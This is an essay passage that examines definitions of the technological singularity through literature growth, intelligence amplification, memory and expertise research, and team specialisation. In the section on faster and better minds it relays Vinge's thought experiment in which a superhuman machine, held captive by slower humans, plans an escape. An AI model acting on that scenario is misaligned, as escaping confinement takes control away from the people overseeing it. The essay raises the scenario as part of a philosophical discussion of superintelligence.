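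*The strain on scientific publishing* also cites work by Fanelli and Larivière on more than 40,000 scientists, which suggests that most of the historical growth in articles came from having more researchers. After adjusting for co-authorship, they found that scientists were not individually publishing at a higher rate. A person can therefore fall behind even if nobody works faster. In recent years, however, the number of articles has grown faster than the number of scientists, according to the same paper.

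Papers are a poor unit of knowledge because researchers can split one result across several of them. Bornmann and colleagues warn that more publications need not mean more knowledge that people can act on. The figures in the table stay the same if only one paper in ten adds anything, as long as that share is constant. If the share is falling, useful knowledge grows more slowly than the literature, and a person who becomes able to absorb more can keep up for longer. If first-rate findings arrive at a constant pace, as Rescher's law implies, a person who could absorb all of them today would never fall behind.

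The inequality also assumes perfect memory. A person who forgets a share f of what she knows each year has to relearn it, so the condition becomes a ≥ (g + f)K. If g and f are both 5 per cent, she needs to absorb twice as much as someone who forgets nothing. Perfect retention would then let her keep up for about 14 years longer, as would doubling her speed of learning. The formula leaves out the third part of knowledge capacity, the ability to apply what one knows, so a person could keep up with every discovery without making any.

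### Everything, one field or daily life

Keeping up could mean following everything, following one's own field or coping with daily life. These standards give very different dates.

The National Science Board counted 3.5 million science and engineering articles worldwide in 2024, according to the Association of American Universities. Fraser (2010), in the *BMJ* paper *On the impossibility of being expert*, imagined a full-time reader who gets through five papers an hour, eight hours a day, five days a week, 50 weeks a year. That reader would finish 10,000 papers a year, so 350 such readers would need a year to read the output of 2024.

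If we work backwards from 3.5 million at the growth rates Bornmann and colleagues found, one such reader could have kept up with all of science until around 1890, and a reader ten times as fast until about 1952. These dates are rough because the databases cover different things, but moving them by twenty years would not change the conclusion. By this standard, the tenfold learner and everyone else are already past the singularity. The world did not change in any particular way in 1890, so the standard is too strict to mark a turning point.

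Following a single field is more realistic. Fraser and a co-author considered echocardiography, the use of ultrasound to examine the heart. A newcomer reading at full pace, 10,000 papers a year, would need over 11 years to finish the papers that already mentioned it, and by then more than 82,000 new ones would have appeared. Because about 7,200 new papers would appear each year, the reader would reduce the backlog by only 2,800 a year and take almost 41 years to catch up completely. Someone reading ten times as fast would reduce it by about 93,000 a year and catch up in 15 months, about one thirty-third of the time.

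A cardiac imaging specialist who had already caught up would have to read 30 papers a week, or about 1,560 a year, to follow echocardiography alone. The average specialist reads 322 a year. If the field grew at the general rate of 5.08 per cent, a specialist reading at that pace would have fallen behind in the late 1970s, and a person who absorbed ten times as much would have kept up until about 2025.

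Keeping up is far easier for someone who reads only the best evidence. Fraser found that researchers published about 26 controlled clinical trials on echocardiography a year in the 2000s, and the number was not increasing, so anyone could keep up by reading one every two weeks. But he thought reading only trials would not work in practice, because they supported only 2.4 per cent of the diagnostic recommendations in the leading American guidelines. He concluded that reading the literature had become a collective task. Specialists already keep up by dividing it among themselves.

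Most people never read the scientific literature, and for them keeping up means coping with its effects. In *Why the Singularity won't be as big a deal as you might think*, the mathematician Samuel Arbesman (2012) describes how the researchers Chris Magee and Tessaleno Devezas examined the growth of Portugal's empire in the fifteenth century and the increasing precision of clocks over about a thousand years. Both changes followed exponential curves and arguably crossed a threshold like a singularity. The researchers found resistance to the clocks but no record of "clock riots".

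Two examples are not enough to show that people will cope with any change. A clock is also easy to adapt to, because its owner can read the time without understanding the mechanism. And the people living on the coasts that Portugal took over may have found the growth of its empire harder to cope with than the Portuguese did.

Arbesman also mentions the international list of diseases and causes of death, which grew from about 150 categories in 1893 to 12,420 codes in 1990. That is about 4.7 per cent a year, close to the growth rate of the scientific literature. Doctors cope by looking codes up.

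Wheatley later turns from knowing about inventions to adapting to them. He estimates that, at an average British salary, a machine that already knows a job has a £500 advantage over a person who needs a week to learn it, and an £80,000 advantage over one who needs a degree. This gives a version of the keep-up definition that most people would notice, in which a person copes as long as new skills take less time to learn than old ones take to become useless. If a skill takes three years to learn and then stays in demand for three, a person spends half of their working life training. Someone who learns ten times as fast spends about a tenth of it.

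### The amplified person and the onlookers

So far the reference person's gain has not affected how much there is to absorb. But people who learn more may also discover more. In a world of ten million researchers, suppose intelligence amplification lets one of them absorb and produce ten times as much knowledge. At 4.1 per cent growth, this postpones her own singularity by 57 years. She also adds as much new knowledge as nine extra researchers would, which brings everyone else's singularity forward by about 12 minutes.

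If a million of the ten million gain the same ability, total output almost doubles, and the other nine million fall behind 16 years earlier than they otherwise would. The amplified million also have more to absorb, so amplification delays their falling behind by 41 years instead of 57. If all ten million are amplified, absorption and output both rise tenfold, so everyone falls behind at the same time as they would have without amplification.

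They could even fall behind sooner. These figures assume that output jumps once and then grows at its old rate. But if knowledge feeds fully into further discovery, as it does when φ is 1 in the growth model, the growth rate itself rises tenfold. A person who can absorb twice the yearly addition can keep up for 17 years when output grows at 4.1 per cent a year. At 41 per cent, she can keep up for only two years, even with absorption and output both ten times as high.

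Intelligence amplification can thus postpone the singularity for the person who has it and hasten it for those who don't. But others might not reach it sooner if, for example, an amplified researcher spends her time writing explanations that help them absorb more, or tells nobody what she has learned.

How long anyone remains an onlooker depends on how quickly the technology spreads. In the 1998 discussion, Sandberg argued that if technological change builds on itself faster than knowledge spreads, differences between groups will grow. But he thought new technologies were spreading more and more quickly. In the 1980s, almost all mobile phone owners in Sweden were rich, but by 1998 a sizeable part of the population had one. An implant that spread in the same way would soon leave few onlookers, but early users would also lose their advantage in keeping up.

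AI assistants may already be raising both how much people produce and how much they absorb. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) used data on 2.1 million preprints, 28,000 peer reviews and 246 million online accesses to scientific documents, and reported a "stunning shift in scientific production". *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends from before 2023 had continued with few detectable breaks. Both findings can be true, because the second study traced features such as vocabulary, structure and co-authorship, which need not change when people write more papers.

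The preprint server arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026. The next month it began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month, citing a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written work. Such papers give researchers more to read but add little to knowledge. Whether AI assistants help researchers keep up also depends on how much more the researchers absorb, which paper counts don't measure.

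### Vinge on keeping up through the transition

In his 2005 lecture, Vinge suggested that intelligence amplification could let researchers keep up as a runaway approached. He thought it might not slow the transition but could allow some thought and control. He also hoped that amplification and the internet would let very large numbers of people follow what was happening and give safe advice.

In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) observed that many enthusiasts found this path comforting. He wrote that for people who were becoming smarter themselves, the singularity "might be as transparent and navigable as past technological revolutions". Under the keep-up definition, a transition that its participants can follow is not a singularity for them. Vinge could still call it a singularity because he defined the word by the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

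Vinge doubted that amplification was safe. If extreme amplification came abruptly, he thought, humans would bring to it what he called their "naturally bloody-minded" character. In 2005 he had paraphrased a friend, Mike Gannis, who argued that evolution had left people with destructive tendencies and that machines built from scratch might have fewer of them. Gannis joked that he would trust only himself to become a god first. Since Vinge saw no way to ban secret military research on amplification, he wanted to encourage public research and let as many people as possible benefit from it. He also thought that amplification could proceed gradually.

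These worries are about what people would do with their abilities, which the inequality does not include. For example, a person who can follow every step of an arms race may still be unable to stop it, or may have started it.

Vinge did not expect biological humans to keep up indefinitely either, though he thought that people and their near-term enhancements could follow the early events and perhaps influence them. The inequality supports him if amplification happens only once, because any single gain extends the time people can keep up by a fixed number of years. For people to keep up indefinitely, their absorption would have to grow as fast as knowledge. In the self-improving line, if a new generation arrived every 20 years and knowledge grew 5.08 per cent a year, each generation would have to absorb about 2.7 times as much as the one before. It is hard to see how a brain of roughly constant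 size could sustain that growth for long.

### The prediction horizon

The prediction horizon is the date beyond which a given person cannot foresee what will happen. Like the other dates in this section, it depends on the observer. Suppose someone can foresee the effects of technology until it has doubled once. At 2 per cent growth she can see about 35 years ahead, and at 7 per cent about 10. The horizon moves closer as change speeds up, but no particular growth rate turns it into a sharp limit. Hanson wrote in 1998 that he saw no sharp horizon, only a view that fades "into a fog of possibilities".

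Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some writers had made unpredictability part of the definition. This is a very strong claim, because it means nobody today could know anything about the world after the singularity. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. He thought some predictions were possible. He expected superintelligences to spread into space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and competing ones to obey some rules of economics. He also argued that their values would come from their creators, so anyone who knew those values could predict much of what followed. He granted that people might be unable to imagine what life in such a world would feel like, but thought they could still predict a good deal of its inhabitants' behaviour.

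The physicist Michael Nielsen objected that predicting requires only a reason to consider some outcomes more likely than others, not certainty. Before the 1996 US presidential election, people had good grounds for thinking Bill Clinton would very probably beat Bob Dole, though nobody could be sure. Physics also limits what any mind can do, however intelligent. For example, signals faster than light appear to be impossible, and that would still hold after a singularity.

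Vinge compared humans facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans can reason about many kinds of mind, including ones more capable than their own. Finney pointed out that even ants can predict some human behaviour. Hanson later accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found little to object to in his milder phrase, "qualitatively less understandable". This milder claim is about whether people could understand superhuman progress even after it had happened, so it fits better with the keep-up definition than with forecasting.

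Greater knowledge capacity would extend a person's prediction horizon less reliably than it would help her follow the literature. The chemist who has mastered ten sciences might foresee that a method from one will soon transform another, because she knows both. But anyone who predicts a discovery in full detail has already made it. If other people received the same implant, she might understand their papers at once and still have no idea what they would publish next year.

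## Definitions by the capacity of the thinker

Vinge's own definition depends on superhuman intellect, not on how fast the world changes or who can follow it. In his 1993 essay, he remarked that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of normal progress. Vinge called superhuman intellect "the essence of the Singularity" and wrote that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". On this view, one would look for a singularity by examining minds rather than statistics on inventions, papers and economic output.

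Two of Vinge's four routes amplify people who already exist, so by his own definition IA could bring about a singularity without any independent AI. He thought IA was very likely the easier way, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Adding to a human mind should be easier than working out what people are and then building machines that are all of that. In his 2010 notes, Vinge wrote that people may "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. "Become" could include the chemist with the implant, though "every" may exclude her, since she has gained only in knowledge.

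The Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", according to the website Explaining the Future. The blog post *What is the Singularity?* (2010), which opens with almost the same words, lists brain-computer interfaces, biological augmentation of the brain and genetic engineering alongside AI. The institute's definition covers any technological method, but a person born with the tenfold learner's abilities would not meet it, even if her mind were identical to one that an implant had produced.

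In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil defines the Singularity by capacity, although his growth curves belong with the rate definition. He expects nanotechnology to connect people's brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, giving them millions of times the computing power they were born with. He calls the resulting expansion of human intelligence and consciousness the Singularity. He says the word is a metaphor for people's current inability to comprehend such a change, but he expects their cognition to improve fast enough for them to adapt as it happens. In September 2026, the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported that he still expected the Singularity around 2045.

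### Fast change without better minds

Vinge thought that progress would level off without superhuman minds. In the scenario he described in his 1993 essay, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work. People would probably see the period as a golden age, but progress would end. Vinge compared this with the forecast in molecular biologist Gunther Stent's 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress*. According to Vinge, Stent explicitly said that transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn that forecast.

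The years before such a levelling-off could bring very rapid change, perhaps enough to meet the rate definition. That change still wouldn't meet Vinge's definition, because ordinary minds would be behind it. As for the levelling-off, Vinge wrote in 2010 that computer hardware still seemed to be on the course Moravec had projected.

Bostrom's world of nanotechnology without superintelligence fails for the same reason. Someone would still have to design each complex device or medical instrument, and he expected several years to pass before nanotechnology made most things. But he did not expect that world to last, because nanotechnology would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a brain. He thought superintelligence might follow within a few years.

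He also considered the reverse case, superintelligence without nanotechnology. It would not turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but he thought it might still be a singularity because important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, especially if those features include thought and experience.

In the same discussion, Max More argued that a lone superintelligence, or even a few, would not accelerate economic and technological development very much, because it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, and would have to wait for the results of its experiments. If he was right, one such mind could meet the capacity definition while the rate of change stayed almost the same. Anyone who thinks a singularity must transform the world will find this result absurd and want to add a condition about consequences to the definition.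 Vinge expected enormous consequences, but he kept them separate from what he called the essence.

### How much more is enough

None of these definitions specifies how much more capable a thinker must become. For the interface route, Vinge writes that users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent", which leaves the threshold to the judgment of whoever applies the definition. The obvious options are above the person's former self, above the best human, or far above all humans.

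If exceeding one's former self were enough, schooling would count as a singularity. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. Vinge wrote that every improvement in people's ability to find and share information is "in some sense" an increase over natural intelligence. He was describing progress along the IA path and did not say that it had already led to a singularity.

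Measuring people against the average human of an earlier date is hardly stricter. The steady rise in average IQ scores that Hanson cited was about three points a decade in many countries. At that rate, an average person today would score about 130 by the standards of a hundred years ago, higher than roughly 98 per cent of the people tested then, yet few would call that rise a singularity.

A definition that requires exceeding the best human could be met by a tiny margin. Garry Kasparov's highest chess rating was 2851, and Magnus Carlsen later reached 2882. If ratings from different decades are comparable, that lead gives Carlsen an expected score of about 54 per cent against Kasparov at his peak. The margin in general ability would probably be small too. If ability followed a bell curve exactly, the most able of eight billion people would, on average, lead the second by only about two points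 on the IQ scale. An implant that gave the most able person another two points would meet the definition, though the change would be too small for anyone to notice.

Such a threshold also doesn't specify what the person must be better at. The world record holder for memorising digits, for example, already surpasses everyone else at one task. In 1998, Yudkowsky expected the first, slower stage of the singularity to begin with the first transhuman, and he would count a specialist who surpassed humans in just one area. He thought this stage might last a generation. But he defined the singularity by runaway feedback, so the specialist would mark only its beginning.

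Test scores do not solve the problem. Vinge thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. If a perfect score were enough, the singularity would already have happened when he made his prediction.

The highest threshold comes closest to what most of these writers had in mind. Good required his machine to "far surpass" the cleverest person, and Kurzweil speaks of millions, but it is hard to say how far is enough. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument of his 2005 book. In the early 2030s, the computing power that people produce each year would equal that of all living human brains, at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil did not think this would be a singularity, because human intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s,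 the yearly output would be a billion times greater, and that would qualify. AI Impacts objected that it is unclear why the later events would transform human life and the earlier ones would not. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of his 2024 book, criticized his Singularity as "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

A threshold stated as a multiple of human intelligence has no clear meaning until someone says which ability to count and how. Computing power can be multiplied, and one person can know ten times as many chemical reactions as another, because reactions can be counted. But "ten times as intelligent" has no accepted meaning. An IQ score shows how someone ranks among people of the same age, so a score of 150 does not mean 50% more intelligence than a score of 100.

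One way around this is to define the threshold by tasks. A thinker might count as superhuman if she can solve problems that no human could solve in a lifetime. She might do so by thinking faster, or by having thoughts that other people cannot have at any speed.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge drew this distinction in 1993 while arguing that people could not safely lock up a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose captors think a million times more slowly than they do. A prisoner would live through a year in about 32 seconds of the captors' time and would have plenty of time to plan an escape. Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speeding up a mind equivalent to a human's. To show why, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years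 of dog life. Chislenko made a similar point in 1998. If people could simulate a small insect's intelligence, a million times more memory and speed would only give them "a lot of very fast insects".

In 1998, Vinge described one kind of weakly superhuman mind, the upload, which is a human mind copied into a computer and run faster than the original. Uploads would seem superhuman from outside, but they "would not become much greater within themselves". More time would not make them greater either. In the 1993 essay, Vinge suggested that a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating loop of tape more than a person. Strongly superhuman minds might exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, and might copy and merge parts of themselves. The tenfold learner has one brain and an ordinary voice, so cannot do any of these things.

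Bostrom made almost the same division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry based on the book, defines the fast kind as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines the other kind as a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, but isn't necessarily better or faster at the work humans can do. It notes that there is no obvious way to multiply such quality by a given factor. Bostrom's third kind, collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller minds working together.

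Bostrom also distinguished what a mind can do directly from what it can do by first building another mind. A speed superintelligence might use its extra time to design a quality superintelligence, in which case both could eventually accomplish the same things. But his terms are vague because "intelligent" is vague. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom's book gives too little space to defining intelligence and uses three quite different conceptions of it.

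In the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan argued that minds above the human level might differ from ours only in speed and size. He imagined a being to whom humanity's most advanced theorems were as obvious as the whole numbers are to people. It would explore further and more quickly, but he expected that a broad-minded human with enough time and interest could understand whatever it found, because people, like general-purpose computers, can carry out any step-by-step procedure. The being would then differ from a human as a new computer differs from an old one, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. If Sullivan was right, Vinge's dog is a misleading comparison, because humans already have the general ability that matters.

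Sullivan allowed one exception, that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold. A person can write the parts down and check them one at a time, but someone who has verified ten thousand steps may still not see why the result is true. If a larger mind could hold the whole argument at once, its greater knowledge capacity might give it an understanding that extra time would not give a person. Whether to call this strong superhumanity or only a very large amount of the weak kind is partly a matter of words, but whether ordinary scientists could reach the same understanding is a factual question.

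### Exceptional memory without exceptional reasoning

Psychologists have long distinguished knowledge from the ability to reason. Raymond Cattell called the ability to solve unfamiliar problems fluid intelligence, and learned knowledge and skill crystallised intelligence. Many IQ tests measure some of each. The two can change in opposite directions in the same person, since reasoning scores tend to decline from early adulthood while vocabulary keeps growing into later middle age. Raising a person's knowledge would by definition raise their crystallised intelligence, but it is harder to say whether it would also make them a better thinker.

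The most famous evidence against this is the case of Solomon Shereshevsky, a Moscow newspaper reporter whose editor noticed that he never took notes. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied him for almost thirty years and described him in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). Shereshevsky could study a table of 50 digits for about three minutes and then recite it in any direction. When tested without warning more than fifteen years later, he could still recall some lists. He turned each item into a vivid image to remember it, and often placed the images along a street he knew.

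In one test, Luria gave Shereshevsky a table whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6, and so on. Anyone who sees the pattern has almost nothing to memorise. Shereshevsky did not notice it and memorised the table as if the numbers were random. He also struggled with metaphors and abstract prose, because each word called up an image that distracted him from the meaning.

Shereshevsky's case shows that a powerful memory does not guarantee powerful reasoning. But he was only one man, and it may have been his images that interfered with his reasoning. The two abilities can occur together, as they did in von Neumann, who was famous for both. His colleague Herman Goldstine recalled that von Neumann could recite pages of books he had read years before.

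People with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can remember what they did on almost any day of their adult lives, provide broader evidence. In *A Case of Unusual Autobiographical Remembering* (2006), Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh described the first known case, a woman they called AJ. She had not been an outstanding student, found it hard to learn things by heart, and did poorly on some tests of abstraction and mental organisation. In *A Cognitive Assessment of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* (2017), Aurora LePort and colleagues compared a group of people who had the same ability with ordinary people on attention, planning, verbal fluency, visual working memory and other measures. The group had only modest advantages on a few tests. Lawrence Patihis and colleagues reported in 2013 that 20 people with the ability were as prone to false memories in laboratory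 tests as 38 people with ordinary memories.

These people remember their own lives unusually well, which is not the same as remembering ten sciences. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a closer parallel to the tenfold learner, a student known as S.F. At first he could repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After about 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79, an elevenfold gain. S.F., a keen runner, had learned to treat groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched from digits to letters, he could repeat only about six.

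### Knowledge that improves reasoning

S.F.'s trick worked because he already knew a lot about running. Knowledge of chess helps players remember positions in the same way, and it can also help them think. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. When the position came from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master correctly placed about 16, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

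The master's advantage therefore came from his knowledge of chess, not from a better general memory. He saw familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks, where the beginner saw single pieces. In later experiments, masters had a small advantage even on random boards, possibly because someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will find a few of them on almost any board.

The same patterns help a player choose a move. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked strong players to think aloud, and found that grandmasters considered better moves from the start but did not look much further ahead than weaker experts. In effect, they recognised much of what a beginner would have to work out. Simon and Chase estimated that it takes about ten years of intense study to reach this level, because there are so many patterns to learn.

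Knowledge also changes how people understand a problem before they start to solve it. In a study published in 1981, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems that looked alike, such as those with a sloping plane. The doctoral students grouped problems that depended on the same principle, such as the conservation of energy, and identifying that principle is a large part of solving a problem.

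These experts may have been better reasoners from the start, but an experiment with schoolchildren makes it harder to attribute their whole advantage to that. In 1988, Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie had 64 pupils read an account of part of a baseball game and then re-enact it with model players. Poor readers who knew a lot about baseball understood the passage better than good readers who knew little about it.

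Knowledge can thus substitute for much of intelligence, but mainly within its own subject. The chess master is no better than anyone else at baseball. It remains uncertain how knowing dozens of subjects would affect someone. She might be no better than before at solving problems that are new to her, but she would encounter fewer of them.

She would also have to notice when something she knows in one subject applies to another. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested this in experiments published in 1980 and 1983. They asked people how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays, when a beam strong enough to kill it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. About one person in ten thought of this unaided. Other people first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups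 of soldiers along several roads at once. Only about three in ten of these readers solved the medical problem, but about three quarters did when the researchers hinted that the story might help.

Many of those who needed the hint had the right idea in memory and could apply it, but had not connected it with the problem. Gick and Holyoak also found that people made the connection more often after comparing two stories with the same underlying principle. Wider knowledge may therefore improve the ability to connect ideas, provided that a person learns the principles that different examples share and not just the examples.

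### What the tenfold learner gains

Suppose first that the tenfold learner has ten times the storage of the best mind today but learns at an ordinary speed. She could never fill that storage, because forty years of study would give her only forty years' worth of knowledge, though she would forget none of it. She would be an exceptional scholar, but the cases of Shereshevsky and AJ give no reason to expect exceptional discoveries from her.

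Suppose she also learns ten times as fast. If a field normally takes ten years to master, an ordinary specialist could master four in a forty-year career, and she could master forty. The experiments on chess and physics suggest that she would think like an expert in all of them. She might still fall short of Vinge's weak superhumanity, because his fast thinkers do everything faster, while she may take as long as anyone else to work through a new problem.

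She could differ most from other people in her ability to connect facts. Suppose she has mastered ten fields, each containing 100,000 useful facts. Her million facts form about 500 billion pairs. Ten specialists with one field each would know the same million facts, but in only about a tenth of the pairs would the same specialist know both facts, while she would know both in every pair.

But she could not examine them all, because at one pair a second for sixteen hours a day, it would take her about 24,000 years. Nearly all the pairs would be useless, so her discoveries depend on how well she picks out the promising ones. Gick and Holyoak's results suggest that ordinary people do this badly even when there is only one story to remember. A tenfold gain in knowledge multiplies the possible connections by a hundred, but she will miss most of the good ones unless she also gets better at finding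 them.

| What the tenfold learner gains | Above her former self | Above the best human | Far above all humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage only | Yes | In memory only | No |
| Storage and learning speed | Yes | In breadth of knowledge | In knowledge, but perhaps not in reasoning |
| Storage, learning speed and ability to connect | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

Her discoveries would determine whether "possibly" becomes "yes". If other scientists could have made the same ones with a few more centuries of work, she would resemble one of Vinge's weakly superhuman minds. If they could not understand her discoveries even after years of explanation, that would be evidence of a strongly superhuman mind, and evidence against Sullivan. If she persuaded them, that would prove less, because people often understand proofs they could never have found.

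In his dialogue with Kurzweil, More supposed that people might become posthuman in stages, with different people at different stages at the same time. The capacity definition allows for this, since one person can pass a threshold while everyone else stays below it, making her the only superhuman thinker in the world. Even if she spent the rest of her life reading, that could be enough for a singularity on Vinge's account of what is essential.

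## Specialisation and the knowledge of groups

The tenfold learner might know as much as ten specialists, but ten specialists can already pool their knowledge by working as a team. If a team counts as a thinker, thinkers more capable than any individual have long existed, and the capacity definition describes something ordinary. If a team doesn't count, one large mind should be able to do something that a team cannot.

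### Why each generation knows less of the whole

In the magazine column *The Burden of Knowledge*, Laurence Prusak describes a friend who took a PhD in organic chemistry thirty-five years earlier. His examiners expected him to have a fairly good grasp of the whole subject. The friend now thinks it would be foolish to attempt this, because the field has grown too large.

Prusak was writing about the work of Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, begins with the fact that people cannot hand over knowledge as they hand over property. A young researcher has to learn what her predecessors knew, and she learns at a limited speed. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can make new discoveries.

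Newcomers can respond by training for longer, which leaves them fewer years to make discoveries. They can also learn a narrower part of the subject, but then they need other people's knowledge to complete their ideas. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin.

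### Evidence from patents and papers

Jones looked for longer training, narrower fields and larger teams in the records of 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The age at which people first appeared as inventors rose by about 0.66 years per decade. As a measure of specialisation, he used how often people who invented alone switched to a different technical field for their next patent, which became about 6 per cent less likely each decade. He left teams out of this measure because a specialist can appear in a new field by joining one.

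Many things changed between 1975 and 1999, so Jones also compared fields. He estimated the knowledge behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their inventors switched fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But inventors started at about the same age across fields, at 29 in 31 of the 36 categories.

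Jones explains this by how people choose careers. If a difficult field required extra years of study without paying more, newcomers would avoid it until the shortage of researchers raised the rewards. In his model, this continues until people in every field get the same amount of education. Those who choose a difficult field cope by learning a smaller part of it.

The evidence on age is the weakest. Jones found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors by matching names and postcodes with a public website, but postcodes were available only for inventors who had not yet assigned their patent rights to an employer or anyone else. A commenter on the LessWrong post *against the burden of knowledge* asked whether ageing populations might explain such trends. They probably explain little of this one, because Jones counted only first-time inventors aged 25 to 35 and found similar trends within narrower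 age bands.

In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi extended the evidence on teams to 19.9 million papers. Their records for science, engineering and the social sciences began in the mid-1950s.

| Type of work | Measure | Start of period | Around 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering papers | Authors per paper | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Mathematics papers | Authors per paper | 1.22 | 1.84 |
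| Social science papers | Share written by teams | 17.5% | 51.5% |
| US patents (from 1975) | Inventors per patent | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Expensive equipment cannot be the only reason for these increases, since mathematicians and most social scientists need little of it. In the arts and humanities, single authors still wrote more than 90 per cent of papers.

Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi also found that other researchers cited team papers more often. In science and engineering, the average team paper received 1.7 times as many citations as the average solo paper in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Removing authors' citations of their own work reduced the ratio by only 5 to 10 per cent. In the 1950s, a solo author was more likely than a team to write an exceptionally influential paper, but by the end of the period, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least a thousand citations.

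Citations do not show why teams do better. Several authors can publicise a paper more widely than one can, and promising projects may attract more people. A later study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) found that small teams more often produced work that displaced what came before, while large teams more often developed existing ideas.

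Clancy, in *What's New Under the Sun*, reviewed a large body of evidence that researchers train for longer, specialise more and work in larger teams. He described this evidence as consistent with Jones's explanation, but other explanations could also fit it. For example, cheaper travel and communication would also make teams larger.

Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis ran a more direct test in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, using the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment. The collapse suddenly gave researchers elsewhere access to a great deal of mathematics that had been hidden from them. After 1990, team sizes grew more in the areas of theoretical mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strong than in those where they had been weak. Mathematicians in the areas of Soviet strength also cited more of the earlier Soviet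 work and became more specialised. Soviet mathematicians who emigrated may also have increased collaboration, but the citations suggest that the newly available knowledge mattered.

The burden need not grow for ever. *against the burden of knowledge* argues that a new theory can make old knowledge unnecessary, as when astronomers who accepted Copernicus no longer had to learn Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles. The example oversimplifies the history, because Copernicus used such circles himself and Kepler tried older methods before he arrived at ellipses. Physics students also still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's. But Jones accepts the general point and names scientific revolutions that simplify a subject as one possible escape from the burden.

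### How quickly fields must multiply

If each person can master only a fixed amount, the number of fields has to grow as fast as knowledge does. Let K be all the knowledge that specialists need to hold between them and M the amount that one person can master. If their fields do not overlap, the number of fields they need is

n = K/M

With M fixed, n grows at the same rate g as K. Jones's model gives the same result when education stays fixed. In it, a person covers a share of a subject equal to the amount she learns divided by the subject's depth, and a team's size is one divided by that share, rounded up. n must also grow at g for people to keep up with new work, since each of n equal fields adds gK/n a year.

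The scientific literature has grown by 5.08 per cent a year since 1952. If the number of fields grew at that rate, it would double every 14 years and increase about sevenfold over a forty-year career. A specialist who stayed at the frontier would then end up covering a seventh of the share she began with. Longer training would hardly help, because an extra 0.66 years per decade adds about 3 per cent to twenty years of education, while the literature grows by 64 per cent over the same decade.

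Actual teams have grown much more slowly than this. At 5.08 per cent a year, the literature grows about ninefold in 45 years, but science teams did not quite double in size. One reason may be that a project needs only some of the fields in its subject. Another is that the literature probably grows faster than knowledge does, and some of what people once had to learn has become obsolete.

A tenfold increase in everyone's M would cut the number of specialisms in a subject to a tenth, for example from a hundred to ten. If knowledge kept growing at the same rate, the subject would need a hundred again after about 46 years. In 1998, Sandberg asked how small a group could be and still keep developing technology indefinitely. He guessed that the answer lay between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. If the limit comes from the number of specialisms the group has to cover,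 a group whose members each had ten times the M could be a tenth of the size.

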